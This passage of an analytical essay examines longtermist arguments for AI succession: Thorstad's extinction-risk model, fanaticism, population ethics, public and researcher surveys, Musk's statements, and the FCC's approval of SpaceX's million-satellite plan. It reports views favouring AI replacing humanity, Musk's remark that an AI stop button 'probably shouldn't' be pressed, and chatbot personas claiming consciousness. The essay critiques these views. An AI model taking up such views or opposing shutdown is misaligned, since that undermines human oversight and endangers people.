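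David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks such estimates are far too favourable. He accepts for the sake of argument that future people count fully, and in *High risk, low reward* (2023) he questions how much of the future anyone can save. Suppose that every century humanity survives is worth v, and that every century carries the same risk r of extinction. Let V be the expected value of the future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r, in which case it gains v and faces the same prospects again:

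V = (1 − r)(v + V)

Solving this gives V = v(1 − r)/r. Surviving the present century is therefore worth v + V = v/r. If the risk is 20%, that is five centuries' worth of value.

Now suppose that someone reduces this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without affecting later centuries. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr, so the gain is

fr × v/r = fv

Even removing all of this century's risk would gain only one century's value, whatever the level of risk, because r cancels. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, and survival would bring an expected five more centuries. Halving a 2% risk raises the chance by only one point, but survival would bring an expected fifty centuries, so the gain is half a century's value in both cases.

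Thorstad's answer differs so much from Bostrom's because Bostrom assumes that a civilisation that avoids disaster now will probably survive for most of its billion years. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20% a century, humanity would have about a one in five billion chance of lasting even 10,000 years. Reaching a better future a year later would also reduce its value by about 0.2% instead of a billionth, because humanity would have about a 0.2% chance of dying out in that year.

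The same reasoning changes the estimated value of real programmes. An earlier study estimated that spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% would, on its most favourable assumptions, save years of life for 13 cents each. Thorstad recalculated the cost with an overall extinction risk of 20% a century, and counted only the reduction in this century's biological risk. The cost rose to at least $250 per year of life, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities.

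In Thorstad's model, if ten billion people live in each century, reducing this century's extinction risk by a tenth is worth as much as a billion lives. Preventing extinction would therefore still be important, although the model undermines the claim that it is astronomically important.

The model also assumes that later centuries will be no more valuable than this one. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that the solar system could support 10¹⁹ lives a century, a billion times as many as the Earth. If humanity filled it by next century, reducing this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 80 million present centuries, even if the risk stayed at 20% in later centuries. Thorstad replies that populations don't automatically grow to fill the available space. Birth rates are already too low to sustain the population in most developed countries, and one projection implies that only 20 to 30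 billion more people will ever be born. He concedes that digital minds programmed to value expansion might come much closer to filling the space. So his reply to Bostrom is also weaker if digital minds count.

### If the danger passes

Longtermists can also deny that the risk will stay constant. Sagan suggested that a civilisation goes through a "time of perils" after it becomes powerful enough to destroy itself, and that it may be much safer if it survives. Thorstad extends his model to allow for this. Suppose the risk is r for N centuries and then drops permanently to a lower level s. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f now gains

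fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s

The first term is never more than fv. The second is the greater chance of reaching the safe period multiplied by what that period is worth, which can be very large if s is small. For a 20% risk that someone reduces by a tenth, the gain in centuries is:

| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
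|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

The gain is large only if the dangerous period is short and the risk after it is tiny. *High risk, low reward* finds little reason to expect both. If technology has made the present dangerous, more powerful technology could make the future worse. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards the Earth. Settling Mars, which Musk defends as a way to ensure survival, would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes this century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for existential risk overall. A colony on Mars would probably not be safe from a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

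Thorstad sets aside one possible reason to expect the risk to fall, which is that AI itself might end the danger. This is the longtermists' best answer. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argue that advanced AI could run institutions that pursue the same goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. *Duration of the time of perils* reproduces Carl Shulman's list of ways the risk could fall, including AI police that enforce a ban on wars of mass destruction for billions of years. Longtermists don't need to be confident that this will happen. If the risk is 20% in each of the next two centuries, and there is a 1% chance that it then falls to one in a million per century, reducing the first century's risk by a tenth is worth about 160 centuries of survival.

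No institution has lasted for anything close to billions of years. Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history, discusses such lasting stability, or "lock-in", in *Weak point in "most important century"*. Institutions that stable would preserve bad values as effectively as good ones, so a civilisation could survive that long without those years being worth much.

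### Tiny probabilities

When the stakes are large enough, even a tiny probability can outweigh everything else. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a defence of longtermism, mentions an estimate of 10⁵² future people. A one in 10⁴⁰ chance of saving them would be worth a trillion lives, more than a hundred times the number of people alive today. A mugger could demand someone's wallet in return for saving those 10⁵² people by magic, and the victim could hardly be sure that the chance of this was below one in 10⁴⁰. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such gambles fanaticism. It looks absurd, and it makes decisions depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate, because no evidence could distinguish a chance of one in 10⁴⁰ from one in 10⁵⁰.

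A good rule that avoids fanaticism is hard to find. If people ignored every probability below one in a million, a company could expose each of ten million people to a separate one in two million risk of death and ignore all of the risks, although it would kill five people on average. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that the problem is more general. Suppose someone with a guaranteed benefit is offered a 99.9% chance of one ten times as large, and each further trade again multiplies the benefit by ten and the chance by 0.999. Each trade looks good, but after about 46,000 trades the chance is one in 10²⁰. To avoid accepting such a tiny chance, the person must either at some point turn down a much larger benefit for slightly better odds, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

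That shows that everyone has a problem, but not that fanaticism is right. A more useful reply for decisions about AI is that the probabilities aren't tiny. Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. If an international agreement could lower the risk by one percentage point, it would save an expected 83 million people alive today, which would justify it without counting future lives. One campaigner's chance of making the difference may be minute, but so is one voter's, and both contribute to a collective effort with a realistic chance of success. This is a good defence of work on AI safety, but it doesn't support favouring digital minds over people mainly because there could be 10³⁸ of them.

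### Whether extra happy people count

There might be no moral reason to create 10³⁸ happy people, even if we were certain to succeed. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that we have moral reasons to make people happy, but that creating additional happy people is morally neutral. This supports the equivalence views of extinction, since people who are never born lose nothing.

The best reply comes from the philosopher John Broome. Suppose a couple could have no child, a child with a good life, or the same child with an even better life. If adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, then having the child seems exactly as good as having none, whichever life the child has. But then the two lives would have to be equally good, and they aren't.

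Defenders of neutrality can instead say that a world with the extra child and a world without it can't be ranked. This avoids the contradiction but creates another problem. Suppose a policy makes everyone now alive slightly worse off and also leads to the birth of one more happy person. If the extra person makes the two outcomes impossible to rank, the policy isn't worse than doing nothing, even though it harms everyone who already exists and the birth is supposed to be neutral.

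Parfit pointed out that if only total well-being matters, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives. Philosophers have not found a theory of population that avoids all such uncomfortable conclusions, so the argument from Bostrom's totals depends on a moral premise that people can reasonably reject.

Someone can reject these arguments and still care about extinction. Johann Frick, a philosopher who denies that people have a reason to create happy lives for their own sake, argues that humanity is valuable in itself and worth preserving, much as a species or a language can be. That reason doesn't grow with the number of people, since ten billion on one planet would preserve humanity as well as 10³⁸ across the Virgo Supercluster. Frick's argument therefore supports preventing AI from wiping out humanity, but not surrounding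 the stars with computers.

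## Who holds these views, and what the public thinks

Few well-known people have said publicly that AI should take humanity's place. Many more expect that it will, or want to transform humans into something else. Critics often count all three groups as successionists.

### Advocates, reluctant forecasters and would-be posthumans

Richard Sutton is the most eminent advocate of AI succession. In his 2023 keynote he said that people should "embrace" it, and asked why anyone would want to keep more intelligent beings subservient. He has since said that the change should be voluntary. Dan Faggella is more direct. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, his first widely reported "Worthy Successor" symposium took place in San Francisco in June 2025, and he told a Wired reporter that it was about "posthuman transition" and not AI that "eternally serves as a tool for humanity". Larry Page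 is often listed as an advocate too, but only on the basis of what other people remember him saying at a party.

A forecast can sound like advocacy when quoted alone. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, said in May 2023 that humanity might be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". He had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. In October 2025 he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable.

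Some people building AI also expect an outcome they don't want. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an unnamed employee of a big AI lab who thinks AI will end up permanently in charge. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he considered it much better than everyone dying, which is what he fears most. Teslo, who had been in San Francisco for only three weeks, found this way of thinking common there.

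Peter Thiel wants people to be able to transform themselves. In June 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether he would prefer the human race to endure, and Thiel hesitated so long that Douthat remarked on it. Thiel said the question contained many others, but when Douthat asked again whether the human race should survive, he said "Yes." He then said that people should be able to change their hearts, minds and whole bodies. Torres compares this to eugenics and concludes that Thiel apparently wants a new species to rule the world. But Thiel was describing changes people should be able to make, whereas eugenicists sterilised people by force. His hesitation is also hard to interpret, because someone who hopes for that much change may not know whether the result would still be the human race.

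Sam Altman has gone further than Thiel in trying to become digital. According to Torres, he signed up with a start-up called Nectome to have his brain preserved, in the hope that someone can later upload it. That is good evidence of what he wants for himself but little evidence of what he wants for everyone else.

The blogger Scott Alexander's position is less clear. In an open letter in October 2026, he wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn humanity to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". One reader concluded that he preferred human disempowerment, and Torres considers him a pro-extinctionist. In the passage itself, Alexander asks for time to solve the alignment problem, making AI reliably pursue what people intend, before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't say there who should be in charge afterwards.

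Opponents also disagree with one another. Torres objects to both AI successors and uploaded humans. Sigal Samuel of Vox rejects replacement but thinks humanity can't stay as it is. Hinton's statement would allow superintelligence under the right conditions.

### Musk's record

Musk has changed his mind much more about what to do about AI than about what will happen. In 2012 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, warned him that superintelligent machines might decide to dispose of humanity. Musk was silent for almost a minute, according to Time's *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, and then invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor the company. *'With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon'* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) discusses his best-known public warning, which he gave at MIT in October 2014. In May 2015 he urged President Obama to regulate AI.

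By November 2018, Musk was saying that humans had to merge with machines or they might end up like monkeys, confined to small pockets of the Earth, according to an interview reported in Axios' *Elon Musk*. He added that he was "still pro-humanity". In October 2024, he gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI "goes bad", while raising billions for his own AI company, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) in *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*. The next summer, he said he would want to be around to see AI's future even if it proved bad for humanity, Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*.

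Commentators interpreted Elon Musk's three-hour podcast with Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 in opposite ways. The News International's *Elon Musk declares himself ‘pro-human’ in recent podcast on AI and future* called it a "pro-human" manifesto. But thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, concluded that Musk no longer seemed very concerned about human survival, as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. Musk said it would be "foolish to assume" that people could keep control if silicon intelligence vastly exceeded biological intelligence, though they could try to give it the right values.

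In July 2026 Musk spoke to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist. According to some summaries, he repeated the 10–20% estimate, but in the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), only Minton Beddoes mentions it. Musk said the risk was "not zero" and didn't give a new figure. He thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control in ten years, because AI would surpass humans in intelligence by far more than humans surpass chimpanzees.

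He then said that even if AI had a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for everyone. This goes well beyond saying that nobody can stop AI. It is also a poor argument by itself, because a risk can be too high to take even when the most likely outcome is good, as in Russian roulette. When Minton Beddoes asked again about the risk, he replied that the universe would eventually run down, so life was "all about the journey". The end of the universe is at least trillions of years away, so it is little reason to worry less about the next ten years.

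Musk still wanted precautions. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* reports that he wanted leading labs, including Chinese ones, to get a week or two to inspect each other's models before release. It also notes that his optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". In the same interview, he said that his real mission had always been to preserve human consciousness, and that AI was now a very important part of it, according to Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026). In August he told employees of Cursor, an AI company he had recently bought, that humans would eventually be unable to control AI. According to Antena 3's *Elon Musk spune că „umanitatea nu va mai putea controla inteligența artificială*, he wanted his own company to be the first to build technology that could control it automatically.

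IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) observed that Musk's October post about the bootloader recast his old warning as a possible success. On 1 December he said he wanted both humanity and AI to flourish. He thought people would still matter partly because superintelligence might prove fragile and humans, who are well adapted to the Earth, could act as a safeguard, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026). Like Butler's hope that machines would keep needing people, this argument has an obvious weakness, since a superintelligence might build itself a better backup. In the same interview, Musk predicted that some people would worship AI, according to Vedomosti's *Культ ИИ и повсеместная симуляция* (2026).

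Musk's July forecast is compatible with his December wish only if people can flourish without being in control, which would be a comfortable form of disempowerment. Nothing in this record shows that he wants humans to die out, but he has become much more willing to risk it.

### The New York symposium

Faggella held another "Worthy Successor" symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Samuel attended for Vox, on condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name. She reports that the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Musk's xAI, and from think tanks that shape the US government's AI policy.

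The audience applauded Faggella's talk loudly. Afterwards, he and a couple of dozen guests went for drinks on a hotel balcony, where a biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution. He said only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said that "on the cosmic level" he was okay with it if no humans survived, because AIs had learnt from human writing and so the human spirit would live on.

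This is good evidence that at least one researcher at a leading company accepts human extinction, but it doesn't show how many do. Some guests were transhumanists who wanted some version of humanity to continue, and others were there to disagree. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, argued that AI could be "just a tool for us", and Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him. The San Francisco event had drawn about 100 people, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity's Future* (2025), while the leading AI companies employ thousands.

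Because of the rule about names, readers can't tell whether the researcher on the balcony runs a large team or joined last year. But if people will say such things only anonymously, the public record probably understates how common the view is. Samuel calls successionism "highly influential", but a guest list can't establish that, because people attend events for many reasons and may have no say in their employers' decisions.

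Jaron Lanier, a virtual-reality pioneer and critic of the tech industry, told Vox that he meets many AI workers who believe it would be good to wipe out people. He says some of them consider it unethical to have a "bio baby" because a child might make them too attached to the biological world. Lanier knows the industry well, but he gives no numbers, and shocking conversations are easier to remember than ordinary ones.

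### Who backs e/acc

Samuel also names technology leaders who have supported effective accelerationism. The investor Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers among the "patron saints" of his 2023 manifesto. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Guillaume Verdon's company, Extropic. Altman once told Verdon on X, "you cannot outaccelerate me".

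These show support for building AI quickly, but they are weak evidence of support for succession. Andreessen writes in his manifesto that technology and markets together may be "the most pro-human thing there is", and that machines work for people. Tan may simply have expected Extropic's computers to sell. Altman's post was banter, and in 2017 he described it as a failure if humans serve as a biological bootloader and then fade away. But Verdon did write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", so it is fair to ask e/acc's backers whether they agree.

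### What AI researchers expect

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, made a rough estimate in 2023 of how many people in the field accept human extinction from AI. Of the AI professionals who had discussed the risk with Critch, more than 5% had argued that extinction would be morally acceptable, and about another 5% that it would be good. Critch was working from memory, and people who discuss extinction with a safety researcher aren't a random sample, so the true share in the field could be well above or below one in ten.

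Surveys of AI researchers are much larger, but they mostly measure what researchers expect to happen. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. When asked for the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", respondents gave a median answer of 5% and an average of about 16%. The median was 10% for another version of the question, which specified humans' inability to control AI as the cause.

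Answers to the second version should have been lower, because losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome. They were higher, which suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate. Only about 15% of the researchers invited took part. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment and leaves out whether either would be bad, so an answer of 10% could come from someone who fears the outcome, like Hinton, or someone who might welcome it, like Faggella.

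In a smaller survey, published in 2025, Severin Field questioned 111 AI experts and found two clusters, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Successionists and people who fear extinction would both belong mostly in the second cluster, because they agree about what AI could become, even though they disagree about whether to welcome it.

### What the public wants

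Polls show that many people oppose building superintelligence, at least for now. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against AI risks, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, and 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until someone had proved it safe and controllable or should never be developed. Only 5% supported fast development without regulation. In Britain, YouGov polled 2,344 adults in January 2025 for Control AI, another campaign group, and 60% favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans.

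Campaigners choose questions that suit them, and few people would object to waiting for proof of safety. But the Sentience Institute, which studies moral concern for digital minds and so has less reason to want a ban, found something similar. In its 2023 survey of American adults, published in 2025 by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, 63% supported banning smarter-than-human AI and 69% supported banning sentient AI.

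That is bad news for Faggella, who thinks a successor must be conscious to deserve the future. Consciousness may make AI more valuable, but it doesn't seem to make people more willing to see it built. Yet 38% of respondents also supported legal rights for sentient AI, so the respondents weren't simply indifferent to such machines. A person can consistently oppose building sentient AI and want it to have rights if it exists, just as they can oppose breeding more stray dogs and want existing ones treated well.

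In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Those results don't show what people think about AI in the far future. The questions about bans also don't show how many people would accept an AI successor if it were safe, peaceful and conscious, although the numbers give little reason to expect a majority.

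### How people judge extinction

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber (2019) put a thought experiment by Derek Parfit to 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. People who chose the second and third considered extinction uniquely bad.

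In the American sample, the answers depended heavily on the version of the question:

| Version | Share who found extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|
| Standard question about humans | 23% |
| The species is zebras | 44% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% |
| Participants are told to consider the long-term consequences | 50% |
| Survivors' descendants would build a utopia | 77% |

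When the catastrophe killed nobody, or when the question drew attention to later centuries, about twice as many people thought extinction involved a special loss than in the standard version. This suggests that the billions of deaths in the standard version distract people from the future. That is a simpler explanation of the standard result than support for the equivalence view, on which extinction is only as bad as the deaths and suffering it involves.

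The utopia result is the most useful one for longtermists because it shows that most people care about losing an excellent future, but it doesn't show whether they would be happy for non-humans to have that future instead. Researchers could test this by adding a version in which humanity dies out and conscious machines build the utopia. If about 77% still found extinction uniquely bad, people would seem to care about a *human* future in particular. If the share fell sharply, Shiller and Faggella would have more support than the polls suggest.

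In nine later studies with 5,776 participants, Caviola and three colleagues (2022) found that people think it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. Most participants therefore disagreed with Narveson, who is neutral about creating happy people. That doesn't prove him wrong, but it means his view isn't simply common sense.

Matthew Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2023) ran five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China on how much priority preventing human extinction deserves. The Americans' median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%. Participants thought the chance would have to be around 30% for prevention to be society's highest priority. They wanted society to spend far more on prevention but saw it as one important problem among several, whereas Bostrom advises putting reducing existential risk first. Arguments did little to change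 participants' minds.

### Why people might believe in succession

Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers who described gradual disempowerment, proposed in 2025 that successionism spreads partly because it makes AI developers feel better. Many of them think of themselves as good people but also believe they are building something that could end humanity. Holding both beliefs causes discomfort, which psychologists call cognitive dissonance. A story in which AI is humanity's rightful heir removes the conflict by casting the developers as heroes and humanity's end as progress. People who feel relieved by the story then repeat it to colleagues who feel the same conflict.

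Kulveit describes a newer way for such ideas to spread. Chatbots sometimes claim to be conscious or talk about a partnership between humans and AI in cosmic evolution. Users moved by this may continue and share these conversations, which favours the personas that make such claims. These personas rarely call for replacing humanity, but they may make people more receptive to the idea.

The psychology behind the first mechanism is less secure than it once seemed. In a classic 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell someone that a dull task was enjoyable. Students who received $1 later rated the task more highly than those who received $20, presumably because $20 was reason enough to lie without changing their minds. In 2024, a team from 39 laboratories published a test of a similar effect with 4,898 participants. Writing an essay against their own views shifted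 participants' attitudes. The theory predicts a larger shift when people feel free to refuse, but the team did not find one.

The 1959 result also creates a difficulty for Kulveit. Leading AI companies pay extremely well, so their employees have an obvious reason to do the work and should feel less need for a cosmic one. But few people like to think they are endangering the world for money, so high pay might make the discomfort worse.

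Musk's record fits the hypothesis fairly well. He feared AI, then founded companies to build it, and later decided to "look on the bright side". But it also fits his own explanation, that he tried to slow AI down, failed, and concluded that nobody could stop it. Teslo's acquaintance fits less well, because he builds AI and expects to lose control of it but hasn't persuaded himself that this is good. Resignation seems to relieve some of the discomfort too. The idea also has other sources, since Butler imagined mechanical successors long before anyone could build one, and Shiller defended them as a philosopher.

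A better test would compare people in different jobs. If Kulveit is right, successionism should be most common among developers who think their own work is dangerous, rarer among those who think it's harmless, and rarer still among equally well-informed people who don't build AI. It should also become less common among people who leave the industry. If people are instead persuaded by the arguments, their jobs should matter much less.

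Even a successful test wouldn't show that successionism is false, because people can believe true things for bad reasons. The same applies to belief in AI doom. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people enjoy this belief because it makes them feel they have a secret insight, but even if he is right, AI could still be dangerous.

Kulveit's hypothesis would still matter if it were true. Outsiders usually have some reason to take a claim more seriously when many experts accept it, but much less if the experts would have accepted it anyway because it comforts them. A developer's belief that AI deserves to inherit the world would then be weak evidence that it does, and people would have to judge Shiller's premises for themselves.

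## How cosmic claims have entered government decisions

On 30 January 2026, SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses the commercial use of radio, to operate up to one million satellites as data centres. In its application, SpaceX called them the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that can use the full power of its star.

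Five days later the FCC invited public comment. Its notice, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), quotes the phrase in its first paragraph and attributes it to SpaceX. A footnote describes the Kardashev scale as "hypothetical" and cites Kardashev's 1964 paper. MeriTalk's *FCC weighs SpaceX proposal for orbital data centers* reports that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, repeated the phrase on X and added that the system would "serve other purposes, according to the applicant". SpaceX relied almost entirely on those other purposes when it had to defend the plan.

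### What SpaceX asked for

The satellites, which SpaceX later named Starmind, would orbit 500 to 2,000 kilometres up. They would communicate mostly by laser, with each other and with SpaceX's existing Starlink internet satellites. The Commission had a say in the project because the satellites would use radio as a backup.

SpaceX also wanted exemptions from rules that stop companies from hoarding radio frequencies. The Commission normally considers competing applications together, so that the first company to apply can't shut out the rest. The rules in force in January also required a company to launch half its satellites within six years and all of them within nine, and to post a bond that rose from $1 million to $5 million. SpaceX's *Waiver Requests* argues that none of this was necessary, because SpaceX would rarely use the frequencies and would claim no priority over anyone else.

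To show that the exemptions would serve the public, SpaceX promised "much-needed" AI computing for consumers, businesses and governments. This part of the application comes closest to a cosmic claim when it refers to a "revolutionary space platform that will benefit humanity".

SpaceX told the Commission that its launch record made the benefits "foreseeable rather than speculative". But before it sold shares to the public in June, it warned investors that orbital data centres relied on "unproven" technologies and "may not achieve commercial viability", according to Ziady in *US authorises SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centres*. Companies routinely list every risk they can think of in such filings, because investors may sue over any they leave out, but the benefits of a system that may never be viable are still speculative.

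### Amazon, Viasat and the crowding of orbit

Amazon, which is building a rival satellite network, called the plan a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). It also argued that the plan would harm competition. SpaceX replied in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), filed on 16 March, that these complaints contradict each other, since satellites that never fly can't hinder competitors.

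They are consistent, because a licence can deter competitors even if its owner never uses it. The Commission adopted its launch deadlines to prevent this. SpaceX's better response was that it wasn't asking for exclusive rights to any frequency or orbit. It also pointed out that Amazon had launched only 180 of the 3,236 satellites in its own licence.

Amazon warned of a "wall of satellites" that would obstruct other companies' launches. SpaceX answered that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres. SpaceX's arithmetic is right. It drew a tube one kilometre wide around each of about 1,500 orbital paths, for a total of some 54 million cubic kilometres out of 1.1 trillion.

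But the danger depends less on the share of space that satellites occupy than on how often their paths cross, how fast they are moving and how many of them can no longer steer. SpaceX's sample layout puts about half of the satellites into 44 dense rings that pass close to the poles. Each of the lower 22 rings holds 11,131 satellites, or one every four kilometres. At orbital speed, one would pass any given point on the ring about every half a second. A rocket could cross that altitude outside the rings, so "wall" is an exaggeration, but crews would have to plan around them.

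SpaceX's strongest evidence is its safety record. The company told the Commission that only one of its more than 10,000 satellites in orbit was inactive. At the same rate, a million satellites would include about 100 dead ones. Most Starlink satellites fly low enough that drag from the upper atmosphere brings dead ones down within a few years. But at 900 or 1,000 kilometres, a dead satellite can stay up for centuries, so failures would accumulate.

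The satellite operator Viasat worried about radio interference from a million transmitters. SpaceX replied that it would switch on a satellite's radio only to fix a faulty laser link, so the interference wouldn't grow with the constellation. That answers Viasat's objection as long as the lasers don't all fail together. SpaceX also asked the Commission to cancel Viasat's licences, alleging that Viasat had used some frequencies illegally for years.

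### Astronomers and environmental groups

The American Astronomical Society asked the Commission to reject the application. Starmind satellites would be larger than Starlink's, and many would orbit higher, where sunlight reaches them long after the ground below is dark. After the approval, the society said the satellites would be "extremely bright objects for longer periods in the night sky", according to KIOS's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026). The satellites' waste heat would also brighten the background against which infrared telescopes look for faint objects.

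SpaceX said it was aiming to make the satellites fainter than magnitude 7, which is a limit astronomers recommend and is slightly too faint for most people to see. It is testing ways to shade the satellites and angle them away from the ground. It could offer less for infrared because no accepted limit exists, but it promised to help the National Science Foundation develop one. SpaceX argued that the Commission had no power to turn these goals into requirements.

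Environmental groups wanted a review under the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of major decisions. They were concerned about pollution from rocket launches and about the metal particles that satellites leave in the atmosphere when they burn up.

SpaceX first argued that the act doesn't apply in space, since it excludes decisions "with effects located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States". This reading is strained because the exclusion depends on where the effects are, not where the satellites are. People in Arizona would see the satellites, and any effects on the atmosphere would reach them too.

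SpaceX's second argument was stronger. The Commission already exempted satellite licences from individual review unless someone showed extraordinary circumstances, and in 2024 a federal appeals court upheld the Commission's refusal to review an earlier batch of Starlink satellites. The Commission had relied partly on European studies that found the pollution from burning satellites negligible compared with other human activities. But that batch contained 7,500 satellites. Starmind would have 133 times as many, so its pollution may not be negligible.

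In its 25-page reply, which doesn't mention Kardashev, SpaceX said it would start with far fewer satellites, measure their effects on the atmosphere and make any necessary changes before adding more. It also argued that computing in orbit would spare the Earth's electricity grids and water supplies.

### The approval

The Commission approved most of the application on 25 November 2026, the day before Thanksgiving. A lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice accused the Commission of using the holiday to hide a decision that ignored the law (Conley, 2026, *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX's 1 Million Data Center*).

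Courtney Reinhard, who heads the Commission's Space Bureau, signed the order, numbered DA 26-1273. Báo Mới's *Mỹ cấp phép SpaceX Starmind triển khai một triệu trung tâm* (2026), a detailed Vietnamese account, reports that the order rejected the petitions from Amazon, Viasat and the astronomers. The order lets SpaceX use six bands of orbits between 500 and 1,002 kilometres, with the upper limit about half the maximum altitude in the application.

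SpaceX had asked to have no launch deadlines at all, but on 19 October it withdrew that request and accepted a schedule under new rules that the Commission had adopted in July. Each deadline falls on 25 November:

| Year | Satellites required | Average added per day since the last deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 137 |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 365 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 684 |

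SpaceX expects to start launching as early as 2028, which would make it easier to deploy the first 100,000 satellites. But in the last two years of the schedule, it would have to add more satellites every month than the roughly 16,700 now working in orbit, even if none of its own wore out. The schedule is still looser than the old rules, which would have required half the satellites by 2032 and all of them by 2035.

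SpaceX loses the authorisation if it misses any of the deadlines, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026). The rule discourages hoarding but conflicts with SpaceX's promise to expand cautiously. If measurements in 2034 showed that satellites burning up in the atmosphere were damaging the ozone layer, SpaceX would have to keep launching or ask the Commission for more time.

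The approval is also narrower than the headlines suggested. TechRadar's *This will be a great asset to America and the world* points out that it covers backup and emergency radio links and isn't a general permit for a million working data centres. SpaceX can't launch any Starmind satellite to an orbit above 600 kilometres until it submits a complete debris plan and gets its licence modified. The Commission's rules require satellites in these orbits to re-enter the atmosphere within five years of finishing their work. SpaceX wanted the option of moving the higher ones into disposal orbits around the Earth or the Sun instead, but the Commission decided that SpaceX hadn't shown this would be safe.

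That condition could affect nearly the whole project. The sample layout SpaceX filed in March put all 998,240 satellites above 680 kilometres. The licence has since added lower orbits, but most of the million satellites still need another decision if SpaceX keeps a similar layout.

The Commission found that SpaceX's plans for satellites below 600 kilometres met its debris rules. SpaceX must report twice a year on near-collisions, failed satellites and re-entries. The Commission declined to limit how many satellites may share similar orbits, because its rules contain no such limit and it didn't want to create one in a decision about a single company.

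### Which reasons carried the decision

According to Báo Mới, the Commission concluded that the licence would serve the public interest by letting SpaceX pioneer a new technology and so strengthen America's position in space and AI. In its announcement, the Commission also cited "rapidly growing demand" for AI computing. The debris rules mainly constrained the project by determining which satellites SpaceX could launch first, and gave the Commission no reason to approve it.

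None of these reasons depends on the Kardashev scale. If the Commission had counted progress towards Type II as a public benefit, it would have needed a way to weigh that benefit against the risk of collisions, and to consider how tiny a step the constellation was.

The Commission has also been lenient with companies with less cosmic plans. In July 2026 it licensed a test satellite for Reflect Orbital, a start-up that wants to sell reflected sunlight at night. Astronomers were just as alarmed, and Randolph (2026) reports in *U.S. approval of giant 'space mirror' satellite alarms astronomers* that the ruling left nobody responsible for regulating light pollution from satellites. When two space-policy groups objected that SpaceX was getting too many exemptions for an untested technology, the Commission answered that it had often made exceptions for unproven ideas, and cited Reflect Orbital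 and four other companies as examples.

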